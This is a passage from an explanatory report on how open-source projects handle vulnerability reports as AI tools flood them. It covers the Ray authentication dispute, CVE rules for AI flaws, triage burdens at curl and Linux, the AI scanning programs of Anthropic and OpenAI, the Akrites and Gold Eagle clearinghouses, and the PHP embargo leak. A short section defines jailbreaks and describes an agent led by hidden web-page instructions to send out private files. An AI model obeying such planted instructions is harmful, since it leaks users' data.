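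But the maintainer's cost rises from nothing to $1.5 million, while the savings go to users. This is the audit problem again, with the maintainer paying. Anyscale also had some commercial reason to leave authentication out of the free version of Ray, because it sells a hosted version that already had it. There is no evidence that this caused the delay. Bad publicity gave Anyscale a reason to add authentication to the free version.

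Changing a default can also cause problems for users. From 2.61, if an organization upgrades a safely isolated cluster without distributing tokens, its machines won't be able to connect. This is a good reason to make the change gradually, but three years is a long time when attackers were already using the open port at the start.

Anyscale's argument that the missing login isn't a vulnerability seems stronger than its argument against adding a login. Users have to secure their own networks because nobody upstream can do it for them, but the maintainers can build a login once for everyone.

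The CVE program has moved closer to the users' position. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect in August, CNAs should generally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. They may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Ray's lack of authentication was documented, but Oligo's conversations suggest it wasn't widely known. The rules don't apply to earlier decisions, so they don't restore the record that VulnCheck withdrew.

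### Flaws in the model itself

It is harder to say what a developer promises to prevent when the product is an AI model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. The model is still producing text in response to text, as it always does, and no developer can promise that it will refuse every such prompt.

Under the CVE rules, CNAs may not refuse to assign a number to a flaw solely because it involves AI, but the flaw must still meet the ordinary definition of a vulnerability, which requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product or its data. Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" defense generally doesn't count as a vulnerability unless the defense is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Many jailbreaks seem to fall under this rule,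 though it doesn't mention them.

OpenAI's policy as a CNA (2025) is more explicit and excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and ways around its content policies. OpenAI also won't assign CVE numbers to misconfigurations, and generally won't assign them to flaws on its own servers, where users have nothing to install.

What counts as a vulnerability is clearest when the fault is in the code around a model. The LangChain flaw got a CVE record because LangChain's code could treat a model's text as one of its own objects, and the maintainers could fix that in a new release. The classification is less clear when hidden instructions in a web page cause an agent to send out private files. The user's data leaks, as in an ordinary break-in, but the cause may be the model's tendency to follow instructions, which a developer can reduce but perhaps not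 remove.

Someone who finds a flaw like this has several places to report it:

- **The model's developer.** OpenAI directs reports of model behavior to separate safety channels.
- **The CVE program, through another organization.** If a flaw is already public and the responsible CNA won't assign a number, a higher-level body in the program has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. MITRE also accepts requests from people who find flaws when the supplier is unwilling to make one.
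- **A separate public database.** The AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), publishes reports on AI systems, including one on the Ray flaw of 2023.

A private report may be enough for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can change it for everyone at once. It isn't enough when anyone can download the model's weights, because thousands of companies may already have copies, and the developer can't update them or even find out who has them. These companies would benefit most from a public record, but a record of a jailbreak would also show attackers what to try, and there may be no fix to install.

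## Triage: who sorts and fixes the reports

Most reports of flaws in open-source software go to the project's maintainers, who have to decide whether each flaw is real, new and serious, and what to do about it. Developers call this triage. Christopher Robinson, the chief security architect of the OpenSSF, estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and Robinson says each report may take two to eight unbudgeted hours.

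### From a report to a release

A maintainer first tries the reported attack on a current copy of the software. If it works, the maintainer searches earlier reports and fixes to see whether the flaw is already known, then rates how serious it is. The rating depends on what the project promises to prevent, which Anyscale and its critics disagreed about in the case of Ray. The decision can be close. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described confirming a seventh vulnerability for curl's next release, then changing the verdict to "just a bug".

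Someone then writes a fix, tests that it stops the attack without breaking anything else, and publishes it in a new release with an advisory. A serious flaw can disrupt the release schedule. In October 2026, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw, and that release also had to fix 21 lesser ones (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

Sorting the reports can take a lot of work even when most of them describe something real. In November, a scanning service from Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, explains that he filed them one by one over several days to soften the impact on the team. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

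| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Many reports suggested a patch, and a few patches were almost exactly right, but most fixes still took human effort. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. He adds that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into.

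### The finder gets the credit

A person who finds a flaw may get a bounty, a name in a CVE record or publicity for a company, while the maintainer mostly gets more work. OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up* argues that AI has made reports easier to produce but no easier to handle. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, normally gets six or seven vulnerability reports a month but got more than 30 between mid-December and mid-January. At two to eight hours each, 30 reports would take 60 to 240 hours, and volunteers do much of the work.

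Suppose an AI tool can produce a report for $5, and a confirmed flaw earns the sender $1,000. Sending reports is profitable as long as more than one in 200 is right. At that rate, a maintainer who spends two hours on each report, at $75 an hour, would spend $30,000 worth of time for every real flaw. The sender has no reason to consider that cost.

Screening reports by the sender's reputation is getting harder because many people now find flaws for the first time. *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), counted 10,326 different finders named in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. Node.js now requires a minimum score on HackerOne, a site that handles vulnerability reports, which should keep out many junk reports. The requirement may also put off newcomers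 who have found real flaws, although they can still ask for help through the foundation's chat.

### From junk to real flaws

Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. He tried to stop the rest with a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but according to LWN it worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. curl ended its paid bounty at the end of January 2026.

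After curl returned to HackerOne in March, almost all the reports it received involved AI, but Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, about 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, quoted by Willison (2026), said he was working more than ever before but still couldn't stop the flood of reports.

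Better reports can therefore mean more work for maintainers. They can reply to a false report and close it, but a true one needs a fix, tests and perhaps an advisory.

Ending the bounty probably removed one reason to send junk, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason quality rose, because reports to the Linux kernel improved similarly at about the same time. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said in a comment quoted by Willison that the private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to around ten a week over the following year, with AI slop accounting for the increase. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to help.

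The Linux kernel's security list was also receiving duplicate reports every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. According to Slashdot, maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had already fixed the problem. Most reports sent to the security team describe ordinary bugs, according to the kernel's new documentation, because the people sending them don't know what the kernel is meant to protect against. Torvalds asked people who find bugs with AI to write a patch too (Slashdot).

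Kernel maintainers now want people to treat any bug found with AI as already public. If several people can find a flaw on the same day, an attacker probably can too, so keeping it secret achieves less. A private list also keeps finders from seeing that someone has already reported the same flaw. curl has also started handling more reports in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. But public reports let attackers who hadn't found a flaw read about it before there is a fix.

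The increase has reached OpenSSL, which provides encryption for a large share of the internet's software. Its team said in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Junk reports haven't disappeared everywhere. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) cites a BleepingComputer report that Google halted its open-source bounty in October because of a surge in AI spam.

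*Copilot or Culprit?* also examined how maintainers responded to 120,918 bug reports of all kinds from 101 projects. Reports of bugs that AI had discovered got less follow-up, while reports in which a person had used AI to help got more checking. Maintainers may have learned to distrust AI discoveries, or those bugs may matter less.

### Bounties for AI projects

The bounty site Huntr, through which a researcher reported the LangChain flaw, began specializing in AI projects after Protect AI bought it in 2023. It paid people who found flaws, and paid maintainers to fix them if the finder hadn't supplied a fix. This partly corrected the imbalance between finders and maintainers.

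Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 of the site's reports, up to February 2025. They found that, despite payments for fixes, 49.5% of the rated vulnerabilities in AI projects were still unfixed, compared with 0.3% in other projects. The other projects' reports date from before October 2023, so there had been more time to fix them, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

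Reviewing a report on an AI project took 85.7 days on average. Four in five reviews took between one and three months, so many must have ended shortly before the 90-day deadline that finders commonly set before they publish a vulnerability. Some maintainers may have timed their reviews to meet the deadline rather than needed all that time.

Huntr has since closed this program and moved to contests, which were due to start in June 2026. Contestants attack simulated AI agents, and software checks whether they have succeeded. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* gives slow, burdensome triage as a reason for the change, and also lists duplicate reports and arguments over severity scores as problems. Maintainers of AI libraries may get fewer reports as a result, but they have lost a source of payment for fixes. The contests also lead people to use their skills on simulated agents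 instead of the libraries that companies run.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a team receives 25 reports a week and can clear 20. Its backlog grows by five a week and reaches 260 after a year. A new report then waits 13 weeks, or 91 days, so the usual 90-day deadline passes before anyone reads it.

If 30% of the reports are duplicates and the team removes them first, 17.5 a week remain, which leaves enough time to clear 2.5 old reports a week. This works only if duplicates are quick to recognize. There are 7.5 of them a week, so if spotting one takes a third as long as handling an ordinary report, they use up all the spare time. If it takes longer, the backlog grows again.

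Small improvements can therefore help a team a lot if it is only slightly overloaded, but they would do much less for a project like OpenSSL, whose reports have increased roughly eightfold. Such a project would need more people, or finders who do some of the work themselves.

### More disclosures, but no clear change in delays

Lbath and colleagues, from NIST and universities in France and the United States, studied what AI can do and what has changed in public records. To assess what AI can do, they used AI agents to search more than 50,000 sources for evidence of AI systems finding, proving and fixing flaws in real software. This produced a timeline of 128 milestones, each of which two of the researchers reviewed. The team concluded that by October 2025, AI agents could do all three jobs without human help.

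AI agents did most of the reading for that timeline. On an early sample of 16 ratings, they chose the same level of autonomy as the researchers in only ten. After the researchers spelled out their rules, agreement rose to 15 of 16. The second part of the study is better supported because it uses public records such as CVE entries.

In the first ten months of 2026, CNAs published 89,749 CVE records, more than double the 39,638 published in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as finder, but most records don't list the tools used, so the true number is likely much higher.

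Despite this, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in how long fixes take. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports flaws to software vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each one. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the latest six weeks, the highest in the series, but that figure is based on only 28 fixes.

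This is reassuring about vendors but is much weaker evidence about volunteer projects. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, and a median of completed fixes leaves out every report that is still waiting, so it would miss any flaw that the team with the growing backlog hasn't got around to. Chrome's large paid staff fixed flaws from reports that name an AI finder in a median of 16 to 26 days, faster than those from other outside reports.

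### Are attacks getting faster?

The security company Mandiant estimates that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, and that by 2025 the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch. By contrast, Lbath and colleagues found that among flaws CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was between two and five days in every year since 2022. Between 24% and 30% were already listed by the day the record appeared, with no trend.

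Both figures could be right, because an average and a median respond differently to extreme cases. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 100 days before it. The average is then about seven days before the patch, while the median is three days after it. The two measures also count from different events, the patch and the CVE record. Most of Mandiant's decline happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so the figures are poor evidence that AI caused the decline.

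The evidence that AI could speed up attacks is better. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to selected partners, turned published browser fixes into working exploits within hours. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information public at the time. Anthropic estimated the cost of an exploit at about $2,000, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026).

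To explain why the records don't show faster attacks, Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have handled the extra work, or that attackers may not yet be using these tools at scale, at least in ways the records capture. The paper's attack data also cover only flaws published up to mid-July. It seems safer for maintainers to prepare for exploits within hours than to rely on the historical median.

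### When the finder pays for checking

Anthropic and OpenAI both fund programs in which paid experts check AI findings before maintainers see them. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. It pays six security firms to reproduce its models' findings, rate them and write reports. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November, which cover Mythos Preview and its other Claude models:

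| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including reports no firm had reviewed | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Some valid findings may also not be vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers agreed that 41 of the 45 findings they received (91%) were real problems, but classed only 11% of the 45 as vulnerabilities. Those findings came from an automated scan that curl had requested, so they may not be typical of what the firms send.

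The share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed is rising slowly. In May, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, they had fixed 12% of a much larger total. Some of the counted fixes may not be due to the program, since VulnCheck found several entries where the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report.

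OpenAI's program, Patch the Planet, does more of the maintainers' work. Engineers from Trail of Bits first ask a project's maintainers what help they want, then spend a week looking for flaws and checking them by hand. They also write patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that its models produce many false positives, so an engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it. The nine participants OpenAI named at the June launch include Python, which most AI software needs, but no AI framework or serving engine.

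Lbath and colleagues compared how many reported flaws got fixed:

| Program | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |

Reports that a firm had reviewed were five times as likely to get fixed as those Anthropic sent directly. Review probably helps, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the firms gave priority to the most serious flaws, which maintainers would also have prioritized. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, sent far fewer reports, which may be one reason projects fixed nearly all of them.

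The 506 for Patch the Planet counts completed fixes, not confirmed flaws. Trail of Bits gives a slightly lower and probably earlier count. Of 2,055 reported issues, it lists 472 as fixed, 207 as having a patch that the project hadn't yet merged, and 1,376 as still waiting for someone to write a patch. Most of the unfixed issues were therefore waiting for a patch rather than for a maintainer to accept one. The program finds flaws much faster than it fixes them, even though it pays engineers to write patches.

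### Is open source a testing ground?

In June, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, urged AI companies not to turn open-source projects into "de facto testbeds" or use the flaws they find there as leverage to win business customers. It also called for more openness, because Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries in its public ledger, but it praised the company for using outside firms and publishing a dashboard.

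Both companies acknowledge the burden on maintainers. OpenAI says its program is meant to reduce it. Anthropic wrote in May that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws. After some maintainers asked it to slow down, Anthropic said it considers their existing workload and the severity of the findings when it contacts them. It says it reveals details of flaws once the disclosure period ends, and publishing them sooner could help attackers.

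The criticism applies best to the reports Anthropic sent directly, which make up nearly two thirds of its total and which no outside firm checked. Anthropic says some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, but its totals don't show how many did. In November it lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of those duplicates.

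The companies' best defense is that somebody else would find the flaws anyway. Stenberg thinks other people would probably have reported curl's 45 findings if Anthropic hadn't. Lbath and colleagues estimate that freely downloadable models are about eight months behind the best closed ones on security tests, so a company that stopped looking for flaws would give maintainers only a little more time.

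The case for looking for flaws doesn't justify sending every finding as soon as a model produces it. Delaying a report of a trivial bug until someone has checked it and written a patch puts users at little risk and saves maintainers hours. A quick warning is usually worth the interruption when a flaw could let attackers into thousands of servers. Most of the findings curl gets from Anthropic's scanner are trivial, and Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings don't improve.

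## Pooled response teams and clearinghouses

A pooled response team takes in reports for many projects, removes duplicates and writes patches, so maintainers have less triage to do. Between May and July 2026, companies and foundations announced at least five schemes to speed up fixes, according to Poireault, and the US government launched its own in July. Any scheme that collects reports also accumulates details of unfixed flaws, so it has to decide who is told about them first.

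### How an embargo works

During an embargo, the people preparing a fix keep the flaw confidential. The maintainers write and test a patch, then send it privately to distributors, which package the software for their users. The distributors build and test new packages, and everyone publishes at an agreed hour. If the maintainers published the patch as soon as it was ready, attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for a package.

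Early knowledge of a flaw is a club good, and sharing it with more organizations raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each organization that knows about a flaw has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the fix comes out. With ten organizations, the chance of a leak is just under 10%, and with 100 it is 63%. But any distributor that the maintainers leave out starts packaging the fix late, so its users stay exposed for longer.

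Makers of Linux distributions and similar operating systems have long shared early warnings of security flaws on a private mailing list called distros. Its rules have traditionally limited embargoes to 14 days and asked members to help with the list's chores, so members contribute work rather than money. Alan Coopersmith, whom Perron (2026) quotes in a mailing-list discussion, explains that projects contact the list only after they have confirmed and fixed a flaw. The list therefore doesn't help a maintainer sort through 200 unread reports.

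### Akrites

Akrites is meant to do the earlier work. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 25 June with 19 founding members, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Red Hat and several banks and telecoms companies. Alpha-Omega provided seed money.

A report is supposed to go through four steps:

1. **Intake.** Someone who finds a flaw, perhaps a bank with access to a powerful AI model, reports it to Akrites in confidence.
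2. **Deduplication and validation.** Language models help group reports of the same flaw, and the team checks that the flaw is real.
3. **Remediation.** The team prepares a patch, and tries to involve the project's maintainers early.
4. **Disclosure.** The fix goes into the project's own code, and Akrites uses existing channels to coordinate the announcement.

Francis Perron, who directs the response team, says by default it won't pass on generic findings. Maintainers should get a validated report with a patch ready, though Akrites will make exceptions for projects that work differently. This approach is closer to Patch the Planet than to the unchecked reports Anthropic sent directly to maintainers.

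Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, reports that each Akrites member must supply one to ten engineers and pay a fee in one of three tiers, with more benefits in the higher tiers. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of Akrites and security architect of OpenSSF, said in August that he had already received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates.

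How fast Akrites can work through its reports depends heavily on whether each member sends one engineer or ten. Suppose it has 3,000 reports. Removing 30% leaves 2,100, and if each takes an engineer two days to check and patch, the work comes to 4,200 days. That would take about 44 weeks with one full-time engineer from each of the 19 founders, and a little over four weeks with ten from each. Each member would be better off sending one engineer while the others sent ten, so the free-rider problem partly returns among the members. The fee tiers give members a reason to pay more, but it isn't clear that they give anyone a reason to send more engineers.

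In August, Akrites had a first draft of its tools and was about to test their security. Its main platform builds on VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's software for coordinating disclosures, and Akrites plans to release the finished version as open source. Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September. How much Akrites has done since then is unclear. It could have fixed a good number of flaws unnoticed, since the fixes would appear in each project's own releases. Outsiders could judge its progress if it published regular totals, as Anthropic does on its dashboard.

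If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as maintainer of last resort. That could matter a lot for the small packages deep in an AI company's dependencies. The promise covers only fixes to the latest version, so a company stuck on an old release would still have to upgrade. The launch announcement doesn't list which packages count as critical.

### Gold Eagle and the other schemes

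The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, does much the same job as Akrites, but with public money. It is based in the Treasury Department, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. At the July launch, a White House official said it was already receiving and validating reports, and that government and industry engineers would prioritize and fix the flaws. Officials were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

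By September, CISA's guidance said that Gold Eagle disclosed flaws through VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. Gold Eagle aims to get validated findings to software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure. Participating companies rely on a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share threat information. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, though renewal had widespread support. The White House official said that without the law the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

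Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat launched in May with $5 billion in backing, is more of a commercial service. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that it exists to help Red Hat's enterprise customers whose package versions are at risk now. It supplies digitally signed patches so that customers can verify who made them. If Lightwell also patches older versions, it would fill a gap left by Akrites, but only for companies that pay.

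The security company Chainguard brought together more than two dozen fintech and other technology organizations in a coalition called Athena, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites*. Chainguard's security chief says banks approached the company because their AI models were finding flaws that the banks were "not equipped to fix". Large banks have enough at stake to pay for repairs to software they depend on, as Olson would have predicted. Those repairs will help others only if Athena sends them back to the original projects.

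The Open Secure AI Alliance is the only one of these schemes whose announced partners include vLLM, LangChain, Anyscale, Hugging Face and OpenClaw. It has more than 100 partners, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the alliance more as a project for sharing tools and AI models than as a place to send vulnerability reports. It lists a research framework for AI agents from NVIDIA, a Microsoft system that looks for exploitable bugs, and Safetensors. Safetensors is years older than the alliance, so its inclusion shows that the partners had something to contribute but isn't evidence that the alliance has produced anything.

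NVIDIA's best argument for the alliance is a recent break-in at Hugging Face. Closed AI tools couldn't tell the defenders from attackers and blocked their analysis, so Hugging Face reviewed more than 17,000 actions using an open model on its own machines. NVIDIA also uses the announcement to argue against restrictions on open models, which suggests that influence over policy is one of the private benefits of joining.

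| Scheme | Who pays | Who sees findings first | Do fixes reach everyone? | Documented output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Members, with seed money from Alpha-Omega | Its response team, then maintainers; members may also get early access | Yes, if all goes to plan | Thousands of reports received by August |
| Gold Eagle | US government, with help from industry | Government and industry engineers | Yes, if vendors publish them | Reports under validation in July |
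| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat, and presumably their customers | Presumably IBM and Red Hat | Uncertain, since it is built for customers | Signed patches |
| Athena | Presumably Chainguard and its partners | Presumably the coalition | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Each partner pays for its own tools | Whoever runs the tools | The open tools do | Tools and code, some of them older than the alliance |

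None of these outputs measures how many flaws were fixed, so it is too early to say which design works best. Many companies have joined more than one scheme. Chainguard and Red Hat each run their own and also belong to Akrites, and an engineer assigned to one can't work on the other.

### Would several clearinghouses just duplicate each other?

When Akrites came up on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, one participant worried that it would compete with the distros list and split the community. Coopersmith and Perron answered that the distros list covers only the last of Akrites' four steps, and Perron said Akrites was already looking into working with that list.

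That settles the question about the distros list, but the new clearinghouses could still duplicate one another's reports. A clearinghouse can recognize a duplicate only if it has seen the first report. Suppose six people find the same flaw, and each picks one of three clearinghouses at random. If the clearinghouses don't share reports, the maintainers will get 2.7 on average instead of six, but Akrites promised a single partner. Akrites and Gold Eagle both use VINCE, which might make it easier to exchange reports. The Linux Foundation also says Akrites will coordinate with governments.

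### Could Akrites take over a project?

A more hostile message, quoted on the same list, claimed that Akrites would declare itself maintainer of last resort whenever a project didn't fix its software fast enough. Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the role applies only when a package has no active maintainer. The announcement supports him and adds that fixes go back to each project "on maintainers' terms".

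The hard cases are maintainers who are slow but still active. Lasse Collin was still maintaining xz when strangers complained that he was too slow. A volunteer who answers email once a month might look inactive to a company with an urgent flaw. Akrites could avoid most of these disputes by saying in advance how long it will wait for an answer and how a returning maintainer can take the project back. Its engineers would at least be easier to hold accountable than Jia Tan was.

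### Should one country hold the store?

The Eclipse Foundation supports pooling the work but objects to putting so many unfixed flaws in one repository, which it expects to be in the United States and under American law. It cites a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including those of allied countries, from using two AI models that were good at finding flaws. The company behind the models switched them off for everyone within hours. The order is apparently the one to Anthropic that The Record mentions, which the government relaxed weeks later. A similar order might stop Akrites from warning a European distributor.

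Eclipse prefers a federation of regional organizations with shared rules and neutral custody of information about embargoed flaws. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as one precedent because the United States started it but governments run it jointly from Vienna. Eclipse acknowledges that such arrangements are imperfect and that some people consider the nuclear one a failure.

A federation could also increase the risk of leaks. Akrites argues that every additional party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. This is a good argument against giving every region full details of every flaw, but a weaker one against dividing up the projects so that each organization knows only about the flaws in its own. The plan to publish Akrites' platform would make it easier to set up such organizations. Eclipse also wants a binding promise not to discriminate between countries,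 but an organization in the United States couldn't keep that promise if the government ordered it to discriminate. The only real protection against such an order is to keep the flaw details in another country.

### A head start for members

Eclipse also says that Akrites' members will get confidential access before fixes are public. Some early access is hard to avoid, because the members employ the engineers who write the patches. If the prospect of early access also leads a bank to send five engineers to fix flaws for everybody, non-members benefit too, but later than members.

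Members who have already protected themselves have less reason to end the embargo, and everyone else suffers if an attacker finds the flaw in the meantime. Akrites has said it will judge its success by how many systems install a patch, and that it will help critical infrastructure before attackers can strike. That priority makes sense for hospitals and power grids, but a small AI company running the same library would have to wait. Installing a patch widely before announcing it also has the same weakness as a silent fix, because attackers can work out the flaw from the new code.

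### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP's security release in October was a well-documented test of a large embargo. It fixed two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP isn't AI infrastructure, but it runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees the first signs of one of the flaws |
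| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report it |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 16 October | Chainguard gets a hint and finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers leak; PHP brings the release forward by a day |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
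| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | Time set for the coordinated release |

The dates of the reports come from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation admits that work on a fix stalled repeatedly after 2024. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a solution, since each option risked breaking other software. The work was also easy to put off because the flaw was secret, the fix had no deadline, and nobody had yet found a way to exploit the flaw. Fixing it became the top priority once Calif showed that attackers could exploit it.

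Several disclosures broke the embargo on 20 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) lists an anonymous post, a leaked screenshot of an attack tool, and public confirmation by the security company watchTowr. Calif also posted a demonstration video by mistake.

Chainguard's decision to release early caused the most argument. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified it by saying that other companies in the group had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that people had only been probing for a way in, and that nobody had reported a successful attack. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with the foundation, because close to 100 vendors were keeping to the agreed date and someone is always probing. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) mentions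 the attempt that Amazon saw, which is consistent with Adermann's account.

Lorenc's case is stronger on another point, because Chainguard had found the flaw in one night and he could reasonably assume that an attacker might do the same. But he gained about six hours for Chainguard's users, while distributors still packaging the fix had to hurry. Chainguard made its fixed versions available to everyone, including attackers who wanted to see what had changed.

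Attackers stepped up their activity soon after the official release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (OpenSSF, 2026) stresses that a coordinated release doesn't protect a server until somebody installs it. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP.

### Can people still keep a flaw secret?

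An embargo makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw on their own before it ends. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of secretly held flaws in a year. At that rate, the chance of anyone else finding the PHP flaw in the 71 days between Calif's report and the release was about 1%. Yet OpenAI reported it the same day as Calif, Wiz followed within two weeks, and Chainguard found it in October.

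RAND's estimate of 5.7% a year misses anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, but one famous case can't replace it. OpenAI and Calif were both looking at PHP in August, which is not very surprising because Calif was auditing it under Patch the Planet, a program OpenAI runs. Chainguard had a hint. Still, Akrites' 30% and the daily duplicates on the Linux kernel's security list also suggest that the true rate is now above 5.7%. Neither is a yearly rate, so they don't show how far above.

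The length of an embargo matters far more if rediscovery is common. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 0.2% over 14 days and 1.4% over 90. If the rate were 30% a month, the chances would be about 15% and 66%. Many finders will report the flaw to the same maintainers, so not every rediscovery does harm, but each additional finder could leak it.

Attackers may also have clues about where to look. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argued this autumn that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes embargoes less effective and faster patching more important (summarized in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) similarly argues that a hint is enough to disclose a flaw to skilled people. Chainguard's experience supports this. According to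 Lorenc, his team knew only that something was coming in PHP, and found the problem with an AI model and a basic prompt.

This creates a problem for advance notices. On 20 October, PHP told its users to prepare for a release the next day that would fix two critical flaws, without saying what they were. The notice helped operators plan, but it also gave attackers about as much information as Chainguard had four days earlier. By then, because of the leak, PHP could hardly avoid giving notice. In future, a project might do better to give such notices hours ahead rather than days.

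Abandoning embargoes would be worse for a flaw that is hard to fix. The PHP team needed ten weeks, and the public would have been exposed throughout. Something similar happened when another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code became public two days after the October release. Its fix was not due until 19 November (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Rushing fixes is also risky. One of the seven critical flaws fixed in the November release existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

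The case for an embargo is still good while a few people are writing the patch, but much weaker in the last stage, when the patch exists and 100 vendors know about the vulnerability. Automated packaging and testing could cut that stage from weeks to a day or two.

### Ostrom's conditions

The PHP embargo depended on everyone's restraint, and any one member could spoil it for the rest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied similar problems in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she identified eight conditions that tended to hold where people had shared a resource successfully for a long time:

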